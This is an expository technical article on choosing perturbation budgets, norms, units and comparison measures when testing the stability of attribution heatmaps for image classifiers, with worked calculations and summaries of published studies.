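# Choosing perturbation budgets and perturbation types for testing the stability of explanations in vision models

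## What a stability test of an explanation measures

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a number, called a logit, for each class it can predict, such as "tabby cat" or "pneumonia". A final step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the largest logit is the model's prediction. The model computes the logits using millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why it classified a particular X-ray as "pneumonia". Explanation methods try to supply the reason. For images, they usually produce an attribution map, a heatmap that gives each pixel or region a score for its part in a chosen logit.

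A stability test changes an image slightly, recomputes the heatmap and measures how far it moved. Testers tend to report the result as "stable at ε", where ε (epsilon) is the budget, the largest change they allowed. The budget is only one of five settings that decide the outcome, so a reader who knows only ε can't tell which test the explanation passed.

### How the heatmaps come about

The simplest map is the plain gradient, which gives each pixel the rate at which the logit changes with that pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages such gradients along a straight path from a reference image, often plain black, to the actual picture, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Its pixel scores add up to the logit for the picture minus the logit for the reference, a property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines as completeness.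 SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages the maps computed from them. Grad-CAM takes the small grids of activations in a late layer of the network, weights each grid by its average gradient and adds them up. LIME divides the picture into patches called superpixels, blanks out random subsets of them, records how the score changes and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients become the patch scores.

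SmoothGrad and LIME use random sampling, so running either one twice on the same unperturbed image produces two slightly different maps. A tester who does not measure this variation separately will count it as instability caused by the perturbation. The other three methods return the same map each time, apart from small numerical effects in the hardware.

Grad-CAM and LIME produce coarse maps. In a standard ResNet (a widely used family of classifiers) that takes 224 × 224 pixel images, the grids in the last convolutional layer measure 7 × 7, so the Grad-CAM heatmap holds 49 values, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. Such a map has no fine detail to change when the image is perturbed, but coarse maps are not always stable. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) compared several methods on a classifier of handwritten digits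 and found that tiny changes to the image affected LIME's explanations most. They attributed this to LIME's sparse superpixels, plausibly, since a whole block of pixels changes score at once when a patch drops out of the explanation.

A stability result depends on the explanation method as well as the model. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue this from chest X-rays in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped before and after further training, on a scale where 1 means identical regions. With LayerCAM, a finer-grained relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 scored higher than DenseNet201, 0.777 to 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, another relative, the order reversed, with 0.643 for InceptionV3 and 0.690 for DenseNet201. The experiment varied the weights, not the images, so it supports the point about perturbed images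 only by analogy. The analogy is close, since both kinds of test compare maps produced by the same explanation method, but the experiment covers just two methods and three networks.

### The test in one line

Write E(x) for the heatmap that a given method produces for picture x, with the model and the class held constant. Write δ for the change to the picture, so that x + δ is the altered picture. A stability test then measures

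A stability test of an explanation measures D(E(x), E(x + δ)), the difference between the explanation E(x) for an image x and the explanation E(x + δ) for a perturbed copy of it. The perturbation δ comes from a family Δ and has size at most ε, and the model's prediction for x + δ must match its prediction for x.

Five choices sit inside this line.

- The perturbation family Δ is the kind of change: small independent shifts of every pixel, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, rotation. For a rotation, δ is just the difference between the turned picture and the original, and the tester must turn the second heatmap back before comparing.
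- The budget ε caps the size of the change, in a unit that suits the family, such as pixel brightness or degrees. Some families have no dial to turn. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) uses horizontal flips, and a picture is either mirrored or not.
- The search decides which of the permitted changes the tester actually tries. That may mean a handful at random, or an optimisation that hunts for the most damaging one.
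- Something about the model's output has to stay fixed. The usual rule is that the top class must not change; stricter rules also limit how far its probability may drift.
- The comparison measure D turns two heatmaps into one number, and a threshold on that number turns it into a pass or a fail.

Published tests differ in how they choose perturbations and summarize their effects. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest distance between the original map and the map for any image within a given radius of the original image. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) averages over random noise. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) samples perturbations at random, then also searches step by step for the one that changes the map most.

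| Test | Family and budget | Search | Held fixed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Any change of up to 0.1 per input value | Black-box optimisation, 200 evaluations (40 for LIME) | No condition in the formula | Distance between maps divided by distance between images |
| Yeh and colleagues | Any change within radius r | Largest effect, which random sampling estimates | No condition in the formula | Distance between maps |
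| *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* | Gaussian noise of strength σ | Average over the noise | No condition in the definition | Average drift Δ, turned into the score 1/(1 + Δ) |
| *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* | Changes within radius 0.1 | Random sampling, then 100 steps of ascent from each of three starts | Prediction, during the ascent | Three separate stability metrics |

The two results listed with 0.1 in the table are not directly comparable, because the searches, the conditions on the prediction and the reported quantities all differ. The first row divides the map's movement by the image distance. If a change of size 0.001 moves the map by 0.02, this ratio is 20, while max-sensitivity is 0.02. Yeh and colleagues show that the largest movement within radius r can never exceed r times the largest ratio. But a map that moves very little in total can still have an enormous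 ratio if it jumps right next to the original image.

### Who wants a stable explanation, and which test suits them

A radiologist may have two scans from the same session, between which the patient shifted slightly. If the model gives the same answer for both, but the heatmap marks the lesion in one and healthy tissue in the other, the radiologist has no good reason to trust either map. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), a framework by US Food and Drug Administration staff writing in a personal capacity, starts from this kind of user. It tests two explanation methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion, while varying the X-ray dose and the rotation. The detector's accuracy stayed steady, but the similarity between heatmaps fluctuated noticeably. A clinician wants a test like this one, which applies realistic amounts of the changes that real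 equipment and patients produce, and a figure for how often the map moves. Pixel patterns that only an optimiser would find have little bearing on a clinician's daily work.

An explanation map can look stable on average under random noise even though a perturbation in one particular direction ruins it, so an auditor needs a thorough search for such directions and needs to know how thorough it was. The auditor also needs the explanation method to be fixed in advance because, as Elangovan and Ting point out, a vendor could publish the flattering LayerCAM figure for InceptionV3 and leave out the Grad-CAM++ one.

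For a developer debugging a model, a heatmap that changes between similar pictures may be a useful finding rather than a fault. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that relies partly on the object in the picture and partly on background noise, which matters for some inputs but not others. If the purpose is to trace an output back to its inputs, they think the explanation should probably include the noisy pixels, in which case the map will rightly change from one picture to the next. If the purpose is to understand the model and what it models, they want the explanation to keep to the evidence the model uses consistently across neighbouring pictures, and they suggest that it may need to be even more robust than the model. A developer may therefore want a test that exposes instability and helps locate its cause, while a clinician wants assurance that there is little of it. *Evaluating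 Explainability* sets no pass mark for any of these users and leaves thresholds to whoever can justify them for a particular task, which seems right because the users' needs differ so much.

### The constant heatmap

Suppose an explanation method returns the same heatmap, such as a soft blob in the middle, for every image and every model. Then E(x) and E(x + δ) are identical for every δ, so D is zero. The method passes every stability test, whatever the budget, perturbation family or search method, even though its heatmap contains no information about the model. The heatmap would also look plausible for photographs with the subject in the centre.

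Yeh and colleagues state formally that a "vacuous constant explanation" minimises sensitivity. They pair sensitivity with a second measure, infidelity, which penalises such an explanation. For a sizeable random change to the image, the map's predicted change in output is the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its score in the map. Infidelity is the squared difference between this prediction and the actual change in the model's output, averaged over many such changes to the image. A constant map of zeros always predicts no change, so its infidelity equals the average squared change in the output.

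Infidelity is one measure of faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model uses. Another check replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map stays the same, it cannot have depended on anything the model learned, and *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, counts that as a failure. The constant heatmap fails this check, and so do some methods that people have used in practice. Elangovan and Ting cite earlier work which found that Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient, behaves much like an edge detector whatever the model's weights. Faint noise hardly moves the edges in a photograph, so an edge detector would probably do well in many stability tests.

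Stability can also mean agreement between retrained models rather than between neighbouring pictures. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) observes that giving every feature an equal score is "perfectly stable" in this sense too, so it also requires explanations to be faithful. When the data make two features interchangeable, a fixed ranking of them can match the rankings of the individual models at most half the time.

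Faithful maps can be unstable as well. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) works through the smallest possible case, a model with one layer: f(x) = H(⟨w, x⟩), where ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the pixels and H is a smooth curve. The gradient map is H′(⟨w, x⟩) · w. This is exactly the model's local slope, so as a description of that slope it has no error at all. Yet it changes from picture to picture whenever H bends, and the more sharply H bends and the larger the weights, the more it can change. Let H(z) = z²/2, so that H′(z) = z. If a small perturbation raises the weighted sum from 1 to 1.1, every score in the map grows by 10 per cent. The instability here comes from the model, and an explanation method that hid it would be describing the slope wrongly. (The pattern of the map has not changed, only its overall strength. A comparison measure that uses raw distance registers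 a change; one that uses correlation registers none.)

Some researchers treat stability as part of faithfulness. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) reports that one criterion in the literature for a faithful method is that it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. This is reasonable when the model treats the inputs alike, but if its reasoning changes between two similar images, a faithful map has to change too, and the criterion wrongly penalises it. Measuring stability and faithfulness separately is therefore safer.

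Stability and faithfulness can improve together. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over a small neighbourhood of each image, much as SmoothGrad does, and in most cases this lowered both sensitivity and infidelity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) also finds that robustness and faithfulness need not trade off, but warns that naively minimising sensitivity leads to a constant explanation. A modest gain in stability may therefore be a real improvement or a first step towards a constant explanation, and only a separate test of faithfulness can distinguish the two.

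### Stable maps and robust predictions

Much of the literature uses "robustness" for two different properties. A prediction is robust if small changes to the image do not alter the model's answer, and an explanation is stable if they do not alter the heatmap. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a photograph of a bull mastiff for which a barely visible change left the predicted class the same and its probability almost the same (0.7308 before, 0.7307 after), but produced a remarkably different gradient map. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) treats this kind of fragility in gradient-based maps as well documented.

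The distinction is easy to lose because papers use the same terms differently. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations, uses "continuity" for similar explanations on similar inputs, partly to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model. It uses "consistency" for agreement between repeated runs on the same input. *Evaluating Explainability* uses "consistency" for what *Unifying VXAI* calls continuity, so a method can have perfect consistency under one definition and poor consistency under the other.

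If a perturbation flips the prediction from "benign" to "malignant", the heatmap should ideally change too, since it now explains a different answer. An unchanged heatmap would be more suspicious. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) goes further and argues that tests which define similar inputs by pixel values or appearance partly measure how well training taught the model to treat similar-looking images alike. It proposes judging similarity by the model's outputs instead. The formula's condition on the prediction is useful even if one doesn't adopt that proposal, because a score without the condition can mix changes in the heatmap with changes in the prediction. A fragile classifier can then lower the rating of an explanation method that worked correctly.

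## What epsilon measures: norms, units and image size

Two of the tests in the table above have a budget of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary 8-bit image. A budget that caps each value separately lets the tester change every value in the picture by up to 25 steps, but if the budget caps the overall length of the change, a tester who changes one value by 25 steps can't change any others. To interpret "ε = 0.1", a reader therefore needs to know how the tester measured the size of the change, what scale the pixel values were on, and how large the picture was.

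### Four ways to size a change

A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for classifiers trained on ImageNet (a large public collection of labelled photographs), therefore has 150,528 values. Here n is this count and δᵢ is the change to the i-th value. Testers measure the whole change, δ, with one of four norms.

- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. An L∞ budget lets every value move a little and no value move far.
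- The L2 norm is √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), the straight-line distance between the two pictures. An L2 budget fixes a total energy, which the tester may spread over the whole picture or spend on one small patch.
- The L1 norm is the sum of all the |δᵢ|. It fixes the total amount of change and leaves its placement open.
- The L0 norm counts the values (in some papers, the pixels) that change at all. An L0 budget permits a few changes, each as large as the pixel range allows. Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, since doubling δ leaves the count where it was.

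Papers use ε for budgets in different norms. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses an L2 budget ε for its attack on heatmaps, whereas the 8/255 common in the literature is nearly always an L∞ budget.

A change of L∞ size ε has an L2 size of at most ε√n, reached when all n values move by the full ε. For a 224 × 224 picture, √n is about 388, so 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 12.2. Random noise spread uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 changes most values by less than the limit, so its typical size per value is ε/√3 and its L2 size is about 7.0. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15 has an L2 size of about 58 before clipping, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

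| Change to the picture | Largest single change | L2 at 224 × 224 | L2 at 32 × 32 | L1 at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 8 grey levels | 12.2 | 1.74 | 4,722 |
| Uniform noise within ±8/255 | 8 grey levels | 7.0 | 1.0 | 2,361 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.15, before clipping | No fixed limit | 58 | 8.3 | about 18,000 |
| A square of 7 × 7 pixels turns from black to white | 255 grey levels | 12.1 | 12.1 | 147 |

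The first and last rows have almost the same L2 length at 224 × 224, so an L2 budget of 12.2 allows either change. An L∞ budget of 8/255 rules out the white square, and an L1 budget of 147 rules out the faint change across the whole image. The choice of norm matters for heatmaps because the white square adds an object to the picture, so a heatmap that marks it may well be correct.

An L2 guarantee covers a much smaller budget when converted to L∞. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives its guarantee as an L2 radius within which no perturbation alters the certified map. At 224 × 224, a radius of 1 would cover an L∞ budget of only 1/388, about two thirds of a grey level. Comparing that guarantee with an L∞ attack at 8/255 means comparing budgets that differ by a factor of twelve.

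Sparse budgets, L0 and L1, are rarer in work on explanations. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) studies heatmaps for CLIP models, which match pictures with text, and uses a budget that limits the number of changed entries. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) illustrates the contrast with L∞. It compares its own attack, which may change every pixel slightly, with an attack on face recognition that made large changes only to the pixels on a pair of glasses frames.

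Two tests with the same L1 budget can use quite different perturbations, because the budget limits only the total change. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three established attacks on classifiers with an L1 budget of 20 on ImageNet. That is enough to turn fewer than seven pixels from black to white, or to move 5,100 of the 150,528 values by one grey level each. Without a further limit, such attacks tend to make a few large changes. Shirian and colleagues added a cap on the change to each value and searched again under both limits. Over 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97 per cent of the attacks' original success, while the median largest change fell by 80 per cent. On one ImageNet model, a cap of 4/255 lowered one attack's success rate only from 89 to 85 per cent. The large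 changes therefore came mostly from how the attacks search, at least for ordinary models; classifiers trained to resist attacks gave more mixed results. The cap has to apply during the search, since clipping a finished perturbation reduced success by up to 88 percentage points more. These figures are for attacks that change the predicted class and should not be assumed to hold for attacks on heatmaps, but a tester who uses an L1 budget can report the largest single change alongside it without further tests.

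The choice of norm does not always alter the conclusion. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), which measures how sensitive network models of the visual brain are to small perturbations, repeated every analysis under L2 and L∞ budgets. The two sets of results correlated at 0.97, so the choice between these norms should matter little for ranking models. The correlation is less useful for judging whether a given heatmap stays stable under a given budget, because two scales can produce the same order even if every value differs.

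### The same number at another resolution

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. At that size, a budget of 8/255 per value allows an L2 change of at most 1.74, a seventh of what it allows at 224 × 224. Conversely, a fixed L2 budget becomes much tighter as the image grows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack, uses an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which is 2.3 grey levels per value if spread evenly. On a 224 × 224 image, the same budget is a third of a grey level per value, and keeping 2.3 would require a budget of 3.5.

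We can use the one-layer model of the previous section to work out how much this matters for a heatmap. With H(z) = z²/2 the gradient map is ⟨w, x⟩ · w, so a perturbation δ changes the strength of the map by ⟨w, δ⟩. If every weight has size m, the largest change a tester can cause is εmn with an L∞ budget of ε, εm√n with an L2 budget and εm with an L1 budget. Moving from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 multiplies n by 49, so the largest change grows by a factor of 49 under L∞ and 7 under L2, and stays the same under L1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the same calculation to explain why many tiny changes can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Real networks may well have smaller weights per pixel when the images are larger, which would shrink these factors, so they are only an upper guide.

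The same epsilon is therefore a different test at another resolution or under another norm. This is a problem even within one dataset, because ImageNet classifiers take pictures of different sizes, and Croce and colleagues had to decide separately how to handle this. For a model that takes 384 × 384 pixels, 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 20.9, compared with 12.2 at 224 × 224. Readers can do these conversions if a report gives the norm, the pixel scale and the input size. Results at different sizes are easier to compare if the L2 length is divided by √n, where n is the number of values in the input, because this gives the typical change per value.

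### Two unit errors

For most classifiers, the software first normalises pixel values from the 0-to-1 scale by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation, which is usually 0.229 for the red channel of ImageNet pictures. A change of 8/255, or 0.031, in the red pixel values therefore becomes 0.137 in normalised units. A tester who adds the perturbation after normalisation and forgets to convert the limit will cap it at 0.031 in normalised units, which is only 1.8 grey levels in the picture. The tester then reports a budget of 8/255 for a test run at less than a quarter of that, and the explanation looks more stable than it is. Applying the converted 0.137 to raw pixels causes the opposite error, a perturbation of 35 grey levels. Testers can catch both errors by undoing the normalisation on the finished image, subtracting the original and checking the largest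 difference in grey levels.

Some early values of ε were given in the units of a model's preprocessed input. In the best-known picture from Goodfellow and colleagues, ε is 0.007, which they describe as the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the conversion that GoogLeNet, their classifier, applies to its input, whereas one grey level on a 0–1 scale is 0.0039. Their ε of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so converting it to grey levels requires the preprocessing code. Shirian and colleagues avoid this problem by stating that all their limits and measurements refer to raw pixels between 0 and 1.

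The other error comes from rounding. A search for perturbations works with fractional values, but an 8-bit file stores only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving the result removes the fractions. With rounding to the nearest level, any change smaller than half a level disappears. Some software rounds down instead, which *DMS* (2024) lists as one of three practices. A value of 100 that the search raised by 0.9 then returns to 100, while one that it lowered by 0.1 drops to 99, so the saved image is slightly darker than the one the tester measured.

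*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) observes that earlier work had largely ignored rounding. This did little harm at large budgets such as ε = 0.1, where rounding rarely affected whether an attack on the classifier succeeded, but at small budgets it can determine the result. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) calculates the expected effect and finds that rounding is likely to remove an update with a small norm but leave a large one almost unchanged. For example, at 224 × 224, a perturbation that spreads the L2 budget of 0.5 evenly moves each value by a third of a level, so rounding to the nearest level removes all of it. When a perturbation is large enough to survive, the rounding errors have an L2 norm of about 0.44, nearly as much as that whole budget.

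Whether a tester should round pixel values depends on the claim being tested. To test what happens when somebody uploads a file, the tester has to save the perturbed image in a lossless format, reload it and compute the heatmap from the reloaded image. If the claim is about the explanation method as a mathematical function, the tester can keep fractional pixel values as long as the report says so, because any instability found may occur at images that no 8-bit file can hold.

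### Where 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 come from

The usual budgets come from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clearest argument for a particular size. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. This argument supports an L∞ budget of about one grey level, but not a budget of eight.

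Kurakin and colleagues measured ε in whole grey levels and tried values from 2 to 128 on ImageNet. Their simplest attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest values. They kept ε at 16 or below in the rest of their experiments, because the attacks still worked well and viewers would take such changes for slight noise, if they noticed them at all. A year later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10, and 0.3 on a 0–1 scale for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, which is a reason to keep the budget small but doesn't explain why they chose 8.

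Smaller values became common partly because larger ones were too hard to defend against. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, trained classifiers with a proof that no permitted change could alter the answer, and used 2/255 on CIFAR. Their method could not yet handle ImageNet. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) used 8/255 for provable training on CIFAR-10 but only 1/255 on two reduced versions of ImageNet. *Fast is better than free* (2020), which aimed to train against attacks with less computation, used 2/255 and 4/255 on full ImageNet and compared its models with those of an earlier method. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) used 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, following earlier papers. The older method it compares with kept 48 per cent accuracy under a 50-step attack at 2/255, 33 per cent at 4/255 and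 13 per cent at 8/255. The paper found all the training methods equally robust at the two smaller budgets, and its own method did better only at 8/255, with 13.4 per cent against 12.9.

In *RobustBench*, Croce and colleagues standardised the customary budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these from the literature, where authors had chosen them so that the true class of every picture stays the same, and they call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. Later work involving heatmaps has adopted the same budgets. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, call 4/255 commonly used for image data, cite *RobustBench* and apply it to medical images of 32 × 32 pixels, a size for which *RobustBench* itself uses 8/255. They show how the gradient map of a kidney scan changes under attack, but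 the attack also changes the ordinary model's prediction, so part of the change in the map may reflect the new prediction. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) attacks only the 5 per cent of pixels that each attribution method ranks highest and reports the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. All the budgets it reports are 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255, so two methods can only tie or differ by a factor of two or more. Because the attack changes only 5 per cent of the pixels, its L2 length at 8/255 on a 224 × 224 picture is at most 2.7, compared with up to 12.2 for an attack that can change every pixel.

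The argument from 8-bit precision carries over well to explanations. If a change is too fine for the file to record, it carries no information about the scene, so the heatmap should not change. This argument covers budgets up to roughly one grey level. Reusing the budget at which the classifier was trained or ranked also has a practical benefit, since the classifier's predictions will then more often stay the same while the tester examines the heatmap.

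The main argument for the larger values is that they leave the true class unchanged. That does not justify using them to test explanations, because the evidence for a class can change while the class stays the same. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets a tester darken one region by 8 levels and brighten its surroundings by 8, which can erase a contrast of up to 16 levels. In a photograph of a dog, this might remove some faint texture in the fur but leave plenty of other evidence, and a heatmap that had marked the texture should then change. On an X-ray, 16 levels might be the difference between a faint shadow and healthy tissue, so it is doubtful that even the true class stays the same. The conventional values are useful for comparison with earlier papers, but a tester who wants to draw conclusions about explanations from 4/255 or 8/255 needs a further reason for choosing them, such as a measurement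 of the noise in the actual camera or scanner.

### Where norms stop being useful

Shifting a photograph 20 pixels to the left leaves the scene the same to a viewer but changes nearly every value in the file, because each position now holds the value from 20 pixels away. If values 20 pixels apart typically differ by 0.2, the shift has an L2 norm of about 78, more than six times what 8/255 allows and more than the heavy Gaussian noise in the table. One sharp edge between black and white is enough to bring its L∞ norm close to 1. The same shift would hardly change a photograph of clear sky, so the norm depends on the content of the picture as much as on the movement.

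*E-LPIPS* (2019) uses a shift of just one pixel as its classic example of a change that viewers can't see but that makes L1 and L2 distances jump. *Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) reproduces a comparison in which a slightly altered copy of an ImageNet photograph is further from the original in L2 than a completely different photograph is. Conversely, deleting a few important edges can greatly change what a person sees while the norm stays small, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out.

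Movements need a budget in their own units, pixels for a shift and degrees for a rotation. Raising the L∞ budget until it includes the shift does not help. If the picture has a sharp edge, the shift requires a budget near 1. Mądry and colleagues note that once every pixel value may change by more than 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey. The larger budget would therefore include blank images, and a heatmap that stayed the same for all of them would be worthless.

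## How much change in a heatmap counts as failure

Even with a fixed budget, whether an explanation passes can depend on the threshold for failure. If a perturbation within 8/255 leaves 60 per cent of the highest-scoring pixels in place, the explanation passes at a threshold of 50 per cent and fails at 70. Researchers have not settled on one comparison measure either. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) lists several methods for training models with stable heatmaps, including two that minimise the L1 distance between maps, one that uses Pearson correlation and one that uses cosine similarity.

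### What the common measures register

- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels in one map that are also among the k highest in the other. It ignores everything below the cut, and a pixel that slips from rank k to rank k + 1 costs as much as one that drops to last place.
- Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and correlates the two sets of ranks. It runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed order). Kendall's rank correlation takes all pairs of pixels, subtracts the share that changed order from the share that kept it, and has the same range.
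- L2 distance is the L2 norm of the difference between the two maps, so it grows when the whole map becomes stronger. Cosine similarity compares the two maps as directions and so ignores overall strength.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, slides a small window over both maps, compares the average, the contrast and the pattern inside it, and averages the results. Identical maps score 1.

The same metric name can refer to different scales. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's correlation as the proportion of pairs that keep their order. Two unrelated maps score about 0.5 on that scale, compared with 0 on the usual one.

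These measures can give very different results for the same change. Suppose a map of 8 × 8 pixels has scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in a vertical line of four pixels, and zero in the other 60. If those four scores move one pixel to the right, none of the old top four pixels is in the new top four, so top-4 overlap falls to zero. A measure that counts any neighbour within a 3 × 3 window as a match gives full agreement, because each new pixel is next to an old one. The table compares this shift with three other changes. In the last column, the 60 zeros are replaced by tiny random scores, drawn separately for each map.

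| Measure | Move by one pixel | Move to the opposite side | All scores double | Only the tiny scores change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-4 overlap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap within a 3 × 3 window | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman | −0.07 | −0.07 | 1 | about 0.18 |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 1 |
| L2 distance (0 = identical) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 5.5 | about 0 |

Only the windowed measure distinguishes a shift of one pixel from a jump across the map. Spearman's correlation is low in the last column, although no viewer would see a difference, because it weights each of the 60 unimportant pixels as heavily as each of the four important ones. The problem is larger in real maps. A map of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 1.26 billion pairs, and if 95 per cent of its pixels have scores near zero, 90 per cent of those pairs consist of two such pixels. Chen and colleagues observe that these scores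 are so small that a minor perturbation is usually enough to reorder them.

SSIM has the opposite weakness on maps with few marked pixels. It scores two blank windows as a perfect match, so if the four pixels were in an otherwise blank 224 × 224 map, SSIM would stay above 0.99 even after they moved to the other side.

The score also depends on k. Chen and colleagues' attack on an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits changed about 5 of the heatmap's top 10 pixels and about 20 of its top 50. The overlap is therefore about 50 per cent at k = 10 and about 60 per cent at k = 50, so the heatmap looks more stable at the larger k even though about four times as many pixels changed.

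### Allowing for small shifts

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) that measures that require exact pixel matches make explanations look more fragile than they are. In place of top-k overlap, they draw a square window around each top pixel in one map and compute the share of the other map's top pixels that fall inside those windows. They do this in both directions and call the results precision and recall. For rank correlations, they first replace each score with the average over its window. They also prove that a larger window can never increase their top-k distance, so a tester who picks the window after seeing the result could widen it until the explanation passes.

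They also propose comparing k "diverse" pixels, because the top pixels of a heatmap often crowd into one small part of the object, which they think makes the map easier to attack. They pick the highest-scoring pixel, exclude its neighbours within a window, pick the highest-scoring pixel that remains, and repeat until they have k pixels.

They tested Integrated Gradients with an attack by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou that searches for a perturbation to displace the top pixels. The L∞ budgets were 0.3 for MNIST digits, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for traffic signs and flowers. With k = 100, plain overlap on the digits and the clothing was near 40 per cent, while precision with a 3 × 3 window was above 90. For one flower photograph, with k = 1,000, they give every variant:

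| Measure | 1,000 highest pixels (recall / precision) | 1,000 diverse pixels (recall / precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Within 3 × 3 | 0.25 / 0.37 | 0.87 / 0.86 |
| Within 5 × 5 | 0.40 / 0.62 | 0.95 / 0.93 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the same pair of heatmaps fails under most measures in the middle column and passes under every windowed measure in the right-hand column.

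Kamath and colleagues also show that under the older measures a random perturbation can look as damaging as an established attack. They shifted pixels of ImageNet pictures up or down at random, without searching for a harmful pattern, and compared three explanation methods on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on one with adversarial training, which means training on images altered to mislead the model. (DeepLIFT scores pixels by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference image.)

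| Model and method | Exact overlap | Within 7 × 7 | Diverse pixels, within 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary, DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary, Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Adversarially trained, plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Adversarially trained, DeepLIFT | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Adversarially trained, Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

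Random noise thus displaced 62 to 74 per cent of the ordinary model's top pixels, but most of them had a new top pixel within three positions. This supports the complaint about exact overlap, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations are stable, because windows also produce matches by chance. If the top 1,000 pixels of two 224 × 224 maps were scattered at random, exact overlap would be about 2 per cent, but 7 × 7 windows around those pixels would cover about 62 per cent of the picture, giving a windowed score of about 0.62. In a 28 × 28 digit image, 3 × 3 windows around 100 scattered pixels would cover about two thirds of the picture.

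Choosing diverse pixels raises the chance score further. With a 7 × 7 exclusion zone, 1,000 picks are spread out enough that their windows cover at least about a third of the picture and possibly nearly all of it. All six diverse scores lie between 0.80 and 0.90, so this measure hardly separates the methods. Choosing diverse pixels also changes the explanation being tested, because the later picks come from parts of the picture that the original heatmap may have scored low.

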